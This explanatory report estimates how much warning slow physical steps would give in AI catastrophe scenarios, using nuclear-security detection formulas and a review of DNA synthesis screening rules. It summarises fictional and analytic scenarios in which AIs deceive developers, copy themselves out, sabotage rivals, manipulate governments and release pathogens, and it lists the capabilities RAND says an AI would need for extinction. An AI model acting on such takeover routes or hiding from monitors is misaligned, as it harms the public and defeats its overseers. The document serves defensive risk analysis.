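# How much warning slow physical steps would give in AI catastrophe scenarios

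## What is a detection window, and how is its length worked out?

AI catastrophe scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people or take control of human affairs, either because an AI system acts on its own or because people use one as a weapon. Many of these scenarios include physical steps, such as growing a pathogen, refining a metal, building a data centre or assembling robots. These steps can take weeks, months or years, even if planning them took minutes, and they leave traces that other people could notice. Whether those traces give useful warning depends equally on how long the remaining steps take and how quickly anyone could act.

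Comparing those two durations gives a detection window: the period in which noticing an activity still leaves enough time to stop it.

### An everyday case: the smoke alarm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008) burned ordinary furniture and household items in two homes and measured how long people inside would have had to get out. In fires that started with open flames, conditions became unsurvivable after 3 minutes on average. In similar tests in the mid-1970s, the figure was 17 minutes. The alarms of both periods were about equally sensitive. Different criteria for what counts as survivable may explain part of the gap, but the newer fires also grew much faster.

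*Improving Smoke Alarm Performance* (Cleary, 2014) compares the time available for escape with the time required. Ordinary occupants spend a median of 35 seconds waking up, dressing, gathering belongings and rousing others before they head for the door. For elderly or less mobile people, the median is 55 seconds. Walking a 27-metre route by way of a second bedroom takes another 26 seconds at normal pace, and longer in smoke. An ordinary household therefore needs about a minute, so the alarm has to sound within the first 2 minutes of a 3-minute fire, or the first 16 minutes of a 17-minute fire. The 3-minute fire is roughly six times faster, but the period in which the alarm can sound in time is eight times shorter, because people still need the same minute to get out.

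The test chairs in Cleary's smouldering fires took between 80 minutes and three hours to burst into flame, and the flames then grew to about a megawatt in only two to five minutes. Nearly all of the time came at the start, when there was little smoke to detect.

### The terms and the basic formula

These four terms apply to any slow process that ends in harm. *Physical latency* is the time a step takes because someone has to grow, make, move or build something, however fast the planning was. An *observable sign* is a trace of such a step that an outsider could notice, such as an order, a shipment, a building or a heat source. The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available response can prevent the harm. *Response time* is the time it takes, after someone notices a sign, to confirm it, decide what to do and do it.

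The *detection window* runs from the first observable sign to the last moment at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. If T is the time remaining when the first sign appears, and R is the response time, the length of the window is

W = T − R

When R is larger than T there is no window, and even a perfect watcher is too late.

*Warning time* is the time between actual detection and the point of no return. Unlike the detection window, it depends on when somebody notices. Suppose a first sign appears 100 days before the point of no return and a response takes 30 days. The detection window is then the first 70 days. Somebody who notices on day 60 has 40 days of warning, which is enough to respond, but somebody who notices on day 80 has only 20 days, which is not.

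Control engineers use a measure similar to T. *Critical-time metric for risk analysis against sharp input anomalies* (2023) defines a system's critical time as the longest period after a fault or an attack during which the system stays safe and operators can still recover it or shut it down. The faults with the shortest critical times matter most, and designers try to lengthen those times so that defences and human operators have longer to respond. Engineers can calculate critical time because they have a mathematical model of the plant. Nobody has an equally good model of a pandemic or a war, so T in those cases is an estimate, and sometimes a rough one.

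Physical signs, such as a half-finished building, are especially useful with AI because an outsider can see them without reading the system's reasoning. Reading that reasoning is becoming less dependable because several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

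### Timely detection at nuclear sites

The people who guard nuclear material have worked for decades on a version of this problem that unfolds over minutes. A thief or saboteur has to cross a fence, get through a door or a wall and reach the target. Each barrier delays the intruder and gives the guards a chance to notice.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) treats detection as a process that begins when a sensor trips or a guard reports something odd, and ends only when somebody has assessed the alarm and judged it genuine. According to the handbook, barriers can slow an intruder before or after detection, but only the delay after detection helps the response. A wall that holds an intruder for ten minutes doesn't help guards who learn of the break-in once the intruder is through. Similarly, slow physical steps in an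 AI scenario don't protect anyone by themselves, since a two-year project discovered in its last week gives only a week of warning.

The principle of timely detection follows from this. John Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for an international training course prepared by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, says that a site must detect an intruder early enough for the response force to arrive before the theft or sabotage is complete. It describes a system that detects too late as ineffective. The response takes time because the alarm has to reach an operator, who assesses it and calls the response force, which then has to deploy.

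The *critical detection point* is the last step at which the time remaining is longer than the response time. A sensor placed after that point, however good, may help with pursuit or cleanup but can't make prevention more likely. International targets for how soon inspectors should detect diverted nuclear material are based on the same comparison of remaining time with response time.

The IAEA turns the principle into a formula. Number the signs in order, from 1 up to K, where K is the last one at or before the critical detection point, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chance that somebody notices each. The chance of missing the first sign is 1 − p₁. The chance of missing all K of them is the product of these terms, so

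P(timely detection) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K)

Catching the activity in time is still only half of the job, because the response may fail. Overall effectiveness is therefore

E = P(timely detection) × P(the response works, given timely detection)

Matter's text calls it a "now-discredited" shortcut to calculate the first factor with one model, calculate the second with a cruder one, and multiply the results. It is better to simulate one complete scenario from start to finish, because the second factor depends on when detection came. A response that starts with 200 days left has more options than one that starts with 91, though both count as timely. The IAEA also notes that analysts often test the response as if detection came exactly at the critical detection point, although in a real attack somebody would probably have noticed earlier.

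### A worked example

A hypothetical project has four steps and involves no particular technology. Each step becomes visible at a known time before the point of no return and has some chance of being noticed.

| Step | Days remaining when it becomes visible | Chance that someone notices | In time for a 90-day response? | In time for a 30-day response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 300 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
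| Construction | 200 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Production | 50 | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Distribution | 5 | 0.9 | No | No |

The chance that all four steps go unnoticed is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.016, so the chance that somebody detects the project at some stage is about 98 percent.

With a 90-day response, though, the window is 300 − 90 = 210 days. Only purchasing and construction fall inside it, so construction is the critical detection point. The chance of timely detection is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 60 percent. The other 38 percentage points are cases in which someone first notices the project during production or distribution, too late to stop it. With a 30-day response, the critical detection point moves to production, and the chance of timely detection rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4), or 84 percent. If the response works four times out of five, overall effectiveness is 48 percent with the 90-day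 response and 67 percent with the 30-day response.

The average is misleading here too. The mean warning time is about 153 days, counting undetected cases as zero, which is more than the 90 days the slower response needs. But a few very early detections raise that mean, and the warning is still too short for the slower response in 40 percent of cases.

A faster response helps only if it brings another sign inside the window. Cutting the response from 90 days to 60 brings in no new sign, so it changes nothing. Cutting it to 49 brings in production and adds 24 points. Making distribution impossible to miss adds nothing at any of these response times. Raising the chance of noticing construction from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts the 90-day figure from 60 to 80 percent, so a defender who cannot respond faster should spend money on watching the early steps. These steps are usually hard to interpret, because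 an order for equipment tends to have an innocent explanation and false alarms are common.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats the signs as independent, meaning that missing one doesn't make missing another more likely. In practice, one agency may watch several steps and miss the same projects at each. If every project it would catch at purchasing is one it would already have caught at construction, purchasing adds nothing, and the 90-day figure drops from 60 to 50 percent. If production overlaps in the same way, the 30-day figure drops from 84 to 60 percent.

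It also treats times as fixed. The simplest software in Matter's course does the same, using set delays and a response time taken from the site's plans, while a fuller version lets both vary. In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath set the response time of an invented nuclear site at 700 seconds, with a standard deviation of 30 percent. In the four-step example, an average response of 45 days would be shorter than the 50 days left at production. But if response times follow a bell curve with the same 30 percent spread, about a third of responses would take longer than 50 days, and the chance of timely detection would be closer to 75 percent than 84.

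The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that each sign can be detected only at the moment it appears. That suits a sensor on a door, but a construction site stays visible for months, and someone may notice it only near the end. If the 0.5 chance of noticing construction is spread evenly over the 150 days before production begins, only the first 110 of those days are early enough for a 90-day response, and the chance of timely detection falls from 60 to 52 percent.

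The point of no return is fairly clear at a nuclear site, where it comes when the thief has left with the material or the saboteur has finished. In a catastrophe scenario, the defender may learn only afterwards when it was. If it comes 30 days earlier than the defender believes, production leaves 20 days instead of 50, and a 30-day response that looked 84 percent likely to start in time is back to 60 percent.

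All of these errors would arise even if the opponent ignored the watchers. An opponent who adapts to them creates a further problem, because the probabilities then depend on the opponent's choices as well as on the sensors. The IAEA deals with this by scoring a site on its weakest route. Its illustration has two ways through the outer perimeter and four through the inner one, which makes eight paths, and the path with the lowest chance of interruption sets the grade for the whole site. In the four-step example, suppose a second route to the same harm needs no construction. With a 90-day response, that route has a 20 percent chance of timely detection, so the whole defence should be rated at 20 percent, however well it watches construction sites.

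How much an opponent gains by adapting depends on the options open to them. Ozkutuk and Chirayath ran 100,000 simulated attacks for each combination of strategy and inside help. The average chance of interruption was 0.86 against an intruder who chose a path at random and 0.83 against one who knew the layout, the defences and the critical detection point. It fell to 0.73 when an insider disabled both a detection element and a delay element on the path. With only the delay element disabled it was 0.77, and with only the detection element disabled it was 0.81. Knowledge alone made a small difference, less than the spread between runs, but the simulations covered a single invented site, and the intruder could choose only from routes that the designers had already drawn.

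A defender who isn't guarding a fenced site has no complete list of the routes an attacker could take. Heasler, Wood and Reichmuth (2007) point out in *Game Theoretic Evaluation of Threat Detection Problems* that in many detection problems a malicious adversary controls what the threat looks like, which makes choosing a reference threat to design against very difficult and often intractable. An estimate of p based on careless past offenders will be too high for a careful one. An opponent can also reduce T by running steps in parallel, and capable AI might shorten the steps themselves.

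## Which AI catastrophe scenarios depend on slow physical steps?

A slow physical step gives warning only if it starts before the point of no return. A robot factory that takes two years to build gives people two years of warning if they can still switch the AI off when construction starts, but none if they lost that ability a month earlier. Authors don't always say when the point of no return comes in their scenarios.

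### Three stories of AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025 as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the key advances, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought the progress they describe for that year could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

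In the "race" ending of AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In September 2027, its safety researchers collect evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo in October, the public is furious, and foreign governments demand a pause. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. By December, the most powerful politicians and generals can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours every day. AI 2027 calls that December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

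The slow physical steps come afterwards. During 2028 the AIs in the United States and China persuade each government that the other is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and directs the human workers who build them. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month, and by late 2029 there are new zones around the world. In mid-2030 the AI, by now a merger of the American and Chinese systems, releases biological weapons that spread silently before they kill, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

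The build-up in AI 2027 is public. Other countries watch it in horror, and everyone knows that the machines could overpower them. About two and a half years pass between the last month of human control and the killings, and construction fills most of that time. But AI 2027 dates the point of no return to before any of the factories is built, so the detection window is zero for every factory. It would be very long if the killings were the point of no return. The signs that came in time were test results on OpenBrain's computers, which appeared about three months before control was lost, and people noticed them. The other ending splits off at a vote by the same committee, before anyone has built a robot factory. In that ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and then to systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control.

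The December 2027 date for the point of no return is open to dispute, though. "AI 2027" says that people could probably still have "pulled the plug" that month, and the factories of 2028 still depend on human builders, who could have walked off the site. By then the political will to stop the AI has gone, because nearly everyone with authority trusts it. A reader who doubts that an AI could capture a government so thoroughly, or so fast, can move the point of no return to 2029, and most of a year of very visible construction then counts as warning. The physical signs are useful as warning in this scenario only if the AI is worse at politics than "AI 2027" assumes.

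*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a takeover that lasts about two years. An AI called U3 automates research inside its parent company while secretly developing goals of its own. People worry that its goals may not match what its developers intended and that they cannot follow its reasoning, but commercial and geopolitical competition outweighs these concerns. U3 covertly takes control of the company's infrastructure and spreads copies of itself to rival countries and independent networks. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, and releases engineered pathogens that cause societies to collapse worldwide. Finally, it outproduces what remains of human governments from industrial bases it prepared in secret, with the help of human collaborators.

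Those bases matter more to Clymer's plot than the robot factories do to AI 2027. U3 needs them ready before the collapse, because afterwards there is no human economy to supply it. If someone found them before the war, governments could still act against something U3 could not do without. But U3 hides them, and the story lasts only two years, so construction can't have begun very long before the bases were needed. The war is the event people can't miss, but it appears to have ordinary human causes.

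Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superhuman AI, tell a third story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself after its developer releases it to business customers, and runs the copy unwatched on 2,000 chips. In the two months after a smaller version is released to the public, its copies earn money, run scams and befriend lonely people. Sable uses a human intermediary to place a few advanced robots in a remote barn, and seeks access to biological laboratories by several routes at once. Three months later, it starts sabotaging rival AI projects. Soon afterwards, a contagious virus that Sable designed emerges from an institute in San Francisco.

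So at least one physical trace, the barn, exists three months or more before the outbreak, but nobody connects it with anything. Police arrest a researcher who says his AI suggested the work, but the logs contain repeated warnings against it from his model, so the disaster looks like one man's recklessness. The infection resembles a mild cold but causes cancers about a month later. By the time the authorities understand what has happened, the virus has spread around the world.

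People then make their position worse by turning every AI chip on Earth over to Sable's public version, because it can design personal treatments. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories start to build humanoid robots to replace the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself, and within about a week it has a kind of molecular machinery whose feasibility is disputed. In terms of the nuclear guards' formula, a higher chance of timely detection would hardly help in this story unless the response also improved. If people had spotted the virus a week earlier without working out who made it, they would have put Sable in charge of the cure that much sooner.

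In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario isn't a prediction, and that any particular path soon becomes improbable as details are added. They think the outcome is easier to foresee than the route, because many routes lead to it. In the book, they compare this to playing against a chess engine, which anyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why did you pick this setup?* they imagine the world crossing the threshold "on some Tuesday that starts out like any other". On this view, watching for the steps in one story would help little, since a more intelligent opponent would take another route.

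The comparison with a chess engine leaves out that Sable starts with nothing outside a data centre, whereas the engine starts with all its pieces on the board. In the scenario, Sable needs about three years before it can do without human infrastructure, and it chooses its virus with that dependence in mind. Different routes may well require replacing the people who staff power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so a defender who can't guess the route can still watch for signs of that replacement.

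| Story | Time allowed | Physical steps | What people notice | Likely point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Nearly three years from the first evidence of deception to the killings | Factories, robots and weapons from 2028; release of pathogens in mid-2030 | Test results and a leaked memo in 2027; later, a huge and open build-up | December 2027, before the physical steps |
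| Clymer | About two years in all | Hidden industrial bases; pathogens | Early worries about U3's reasoning; then a war with apparently human causes | Probably before or during the war |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as told by SuperSummary | At least five months from public release to the outbreak; about three years from the laboratory to superintelligence | Robots in a barn; laboratory work; a pandemic; robot factories | A reckless researcher, a cold, then cancers | Unclear; perhaps the decision to rely on Sable for treatment |

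Three stories make a small sample, and their writers share many assumptions about how capable AI will become. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about what would really happen, though it is better evidence about what these writers believe an AI can't skip. In all three, disease does much of the killing, and the AI prepares some replacement for human labour. One reason there are so few stories, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), is that discussion of a sudden loss of control concentrates on stopping AI from becoming superintelligent, or on aligning it first, and so produces fewer concrete scenarios.

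### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, a US research organisation, started instead from known ways in which everyone might die and asked what an AI would need to bring each about. They published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people died.

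That standard rules out nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

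Disease came closer. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, when a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought that near-total lethality was probably achievable, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. It would have to do this after the people who kept its electricity on had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the verdict: the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out. (The study was a scenario analysis, in spite of that headline.)

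The greenhouse-gas case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some gases warm the planet much more powerfully than carbon dioxide, can be made at industrial scale, and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would leave nowhere habitable, whereas people could survive ordinary carbon emissions by retreating towards the poles. The team called these gases a true extinction threat but acknowledged that it was unclear what AI would contribute. No other case depends so completely on slow physical steps. Somebody would have to run an industry of global size in secret and deceive the people who monitor industrial gases.

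The team concluded from the three cases that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective and control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also need to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, though someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

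The four capabilities can also serve as warning signs, since people can look for each of them before an attack, but some are much easier to see than others. An objective leaves no physical trace, and an AI that is good at deception will also be good at hiding that skill. Connecting AI to weapons or chemical plants should show up in contracts and engineering work, although it may look like routine modernisation. The best single capability to monitor is the ability to run without people, which is the hardest to conceal because it requires machines that can mine, generate power and make repairs.

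Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon also judge that threats of this kind would unfold slowly enough for people to respond. This is persuasive for the gases, as long as people are still in charge, because production takes time, warming takes longer, and a government that found the plants could close them. The argument is weaker for disease. Killing the last isolated communities might take years, but the first and largest wave of deaths could pass much faster, and the survivors might have no laboratories, transport or governments left to respond with. The researchers themselves note that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to later threats. Humanity could therefore lose its last good chance to respond long before it was clear that it was dying out.

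### Does an AI in control need to hurry?

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND measured the wrong thing, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people in a country of some nine million. The Netherlands surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

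If the Observatory is right that the point of no return is the loss of control, RAND's findings are much less reassuring, because RAND measured the time to the last death. Any slow steps an AI took after it gained control would still be visible, but the warning would come too late to help. AI 2027 describes such a case. The AI waits "unusually long" before it turns on people, and most of them see the delay as proof that it is safe. Even in the greenhouse-gas scenario, an AI that controlled the regulators wouldn't need to hide the factories.

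The small number of deaths at Rotterdam shows how little violence an overwhelming force may need to use, but not that anyone can assemble such a force quickly or secretly. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and an air force that had just bombed Rotterdam. Germany had spent years building both, and had openly announced its rearmament in 1935. An AI that wanted to frighten a country into surrender would also need the means to threaten it.

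The AI would then have to stay in control. The German occupation lasted five years and ended because Germany lost the war to countries it hadn't conquered. An AI that depends on human technicians for its electricity and chips is in a similar position, because the longer it waits, the more time those technicians have to change their minds. Only an AI that no longer needs them can wait indefinitely. So the Observatory is right about which moment counts, and that matters more for warning than anything in RAND's calculations about survivors. But until an AI can maintain itself, its control is reversible, and making it self-sufficient is still a physical step that happens early enough to give useful warning.

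An AI can gain power without building anything in two ways. It can use existing weapons, networks and machines, or people can voluntarily give it authority.

### Scenarios with little or no physical warning

Existing nuclear arsenals are the clearest case in which the slow physical steps are already complete, because governments enriched the uranium and built the missiles decades ago. According to The Sociable, the RAND team thought AI could lead to nuclear use in three ways. A government might deliberately bring AI into its launch decisions. An AI might deceive the people who hold launch authority with false messages about an adversary or falsified technical data. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer connections rather than a physical interface.

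A missile between continents takes roughly half an hour to arrive and cannot be recalled. Almost any response that would save a city, such as evacuating it, takes longer, so the launch itself gives no useful warning. Deception could take only hours or days, and it would mislead the same leaders who are responsible for assessing the warning. Only the first route gives a long warning, because governments need time to debate, buy and install military software. Those steps are political and administrative, and they may be secret. Once the system is in service, a launch could come without any new outward sign. Even if some people survived, as RAND concludes they would, a nuclear war would still be among the worst events in history.

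Attacks on infrastructure have even less physical build-up. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 survey of feared routes to catastrophe, includes a massive cyberattack that cripples the systems people depend on. Such an attack needs no laboratory or shipment. The warning signs are digital, such as unusual network activity or a test showing that a model can break into servers and copy itself. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff get such a test result in January 2027, eleven months before the scenario's point of no return. Anyone who isn't watching the networks will notice nothing until the attack has happened and the power goes out.

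If a cyberattack caused a long blackout, most deaths would come over the following days and weeks, as clean water, food and medical care ran short. Engineers can use that time to restore power, so even a fast attack can leave time to prevent the worst of the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) makes this kind of distinction by dividing catastrophe into stages and requiring separate evidence for each: that the harm spreads, that intervention fails, and that recovery fails too. A communications failure or financial collapse doesn't by itself meet the first requirement. An AI that shut down the grid would also cut off power to its own data centres, unless it had a separate supply and some way to maintain it.

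Robots could move from the slow category to the fast one as people buy more of them. An AI that has to build its own robots needs factories, and those are a warning sign. If people have already bought millions of robots for warehouses, farms and homes, the factories were built earlier and didn't look like a threat. Researchers at RAND raise the possibility that such robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times. The players acted as the US National Security Council's Principals Committee and had to recommend a government response to an AI that controls robots, drones and the control systems for infrastructure such as water and power. A committee in that position has to deal with robots already in widespread use, so advice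 to watch for factories would come years too late.

Handing power to AI by consent may require no new machines. AI 2027 relies on this kind of handover for the crucial months. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, does ordinary lobbying very well, and soon becomes something officials can't imagine working without. AI 2027 adds that the plot would still hold if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower version with no acute disaster, in which people transfer important decisions to AI and gradually lose influence until they have no realistic way to regain it. They add that delegation alone doesn't amount to this, because people may keep real decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement.

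Gradually handing decisions over to AI can take years, and much of it happens in public, but it gives less warning than its length suggests because its signs look the same as success. An agency that accepts nearly all of its AI's recommendations may be giving up its own judgement, or the recommendations may be good. The longer people wait, the longer a response would take, because staff leave, skills fade and other systems come to depend on the AI.

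Suppose an agency permanently loses control to an AI system five years after adopting it, and that at the start it could return to human work in two months. If the changeover always took two months, the agency could wait 58 months before deciding to switch back. If each year of use adds another four months to the changeover, the agency could wait only about 43 months, because by then the changeover would take more than 16. These numbers are invented, but they show how growing dependence leaves less time to decide, even if the point of no return stays where it was. An agency could measure its response time by switching the AI off for a week every year and seeing which work stopped.

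## Where could a biological threat be noticed before release?

Engineered disease features in all three takeover stories and in RAND's study of extinction. Someone has to physically make a pathogen before it can infect anyone, and unless they already have everything they need, they have to deal with people outside the project.

Making a biological weapon involves four broad stages: design, obtaining materials, laboratory work and production. Design happens mostly on computers, so the companies that run the AI models and design tools are most likely to notice it. Obtaining materials involves sellers of synthetic DNA and equipment, delivery firms and sometimes customs officers. Laboratory work can stay inside one building, but anyone who outsources part of it to a contract laboratory or a *cloud laboratory* (a largely automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers) has to reveal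 some of what they are doing. Production may need more space and equipment, which gives sellers, landlords and inspectors another chance to notice. Defenders can't count on that chance, because a contagious disease spreads by itself and an attacker may not need to produce much of it.

Some of these traces are easy to see but hard to interpret. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming through the wall of a supposedly empty building. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory that made medical test kits and kept containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. Nobody has shown that its owners planned an attack. Federal health inspectors arrived about five months later, a very long delay if the owners had meant harm. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions a more recent discovery of an illegal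 laboratory near Las Vegas, which led to calls for tighter biosecurity.

Border checks have a similar weakness. Atanda (2026) points out in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it. Export controls also restrict transfers of certain biological materials and technologies, but Mehta and Hopkins note that these controls have mostly relied on lists of named products.

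The best-developed check happens when someone orders DNA. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls this step a critical point of control because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

### How a supplier checks an order

Researchers routinely order custom DNA and RNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want as a string of letters. The supplier then makes the molecule and ships it. *Synthesis screening* is the supplier's check of what is being ordered and who is ordering it.

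When a customer orders synthetic DNA or RNA, software first compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring at least an institutional email address, an affiliation and a delivery address that the supplier can verify. For more sensitive orders, the supplier can ask for licences or contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.

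A match doesn't mean the customer has done anything wrong. Suppose a university group that develops vaccines orders a gene from a virus on the list. The software flags the order, and a trained reviewer looks at what the gene does, confirms that the group exists and works on that virus, and perhaps asks what the gene is for. If the answers make sense, the supplier ships the order. If not, it can refuse the order and tell the authorities, and it keeps a record in either case.

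A DNA supplier that screens orders can hold a suspicious one, and the customer has nothing to work with until the supplier releases it. A two-week review therefore uses up none of the defender's warning time. Most other warning signs lack this advantage. An observer who spots a half-built factory, for example, has to persuade somebody to act while construction continues. Because the supplier can hold the order, screening is useful even when outsiders have no idea how long the later stages would take. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers screening in its chapter on prevention and disease monitoring in its chapter on detection.

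The advantage disappears once the parcel has shipped. If a supplier realises a month later that it made a mistake, someone has to find the customer and the material, and the time available again depends on how long the remaining stages take. Records help with that search. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from June, argues that records would let investigators trace a threat that got past the first check, and that people who know this are less likely to try. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make DNA.

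### The rules in late 2026

Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that nucleic acid synthesis could do harm as well as good. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government published its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

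In 2024 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research money. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but the replacement came 15 months after the deadline, on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. They must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders will go directly from the screening service to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concern they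 can't resolve.

Breaching the policy can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test the suppliers, but it is uncertain whether it will have the money, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

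The policy's main gap is that it works through federal grants, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from any supplier. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 percent of American human-pathogen research has no federal funding. The gap is probably larger than that figure suggests, because someone who wants to cause a pandemic is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. Many suppliers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to.

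Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still pending in November 2026, when NTI urged Congress to merge them into one law covering every supplier. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be introduced again.

The European Union has the most ambitious proposal but no EU-wide duty to screen yet. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business selling or making synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen. National governments would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. The Act would also require reporting of suspicious transactions, and White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes an advisory group that would watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in biology. The text published by the Council of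 the EU cites differing or absent national rules as a reason to act. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

Britain has had detailed, voluntary government guidance on screening since October 2024. China has no national screening rules, but two of its largest suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members agree to check both orders and customers. Both companies attest that they follow the IGSC's screening standards.

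| Place | Binding in late 2026 | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Conditions on federally funded buyers, phasing in until October 2027 | Screening of privately funded buyers; two bills to require it |
| European Union | No EU-wide screening duty | Industry standards; proposed Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom | No general screening duty | Government guidance from 2024 |
| China | No national screening rules | IGSC standards at some large suppliers |

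American rules could affect DNA orders well outside the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and argue that making compliance a condition of access to that market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This is a good argument for the bills but a weaker one for the current policy, which covers only part of the American market and doesn't stop a foreign supplier from treating its other customers differently.

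### How many suppliers screen, and how well?

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that promotes screening, keeps a map of the world's DNA suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the more than 700 suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify.

The true share of orders screened must be higher, because large suppliers commonly screen and fill a disproportionate number of orders. Some suppliers may also screen without advertising it. But most suppliers on the map don't visibly screen orders, and in many countries this is for reasons other than opposition to screening. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS that the suppliers they used did little or no screening, largely because few governments there had clear rules.

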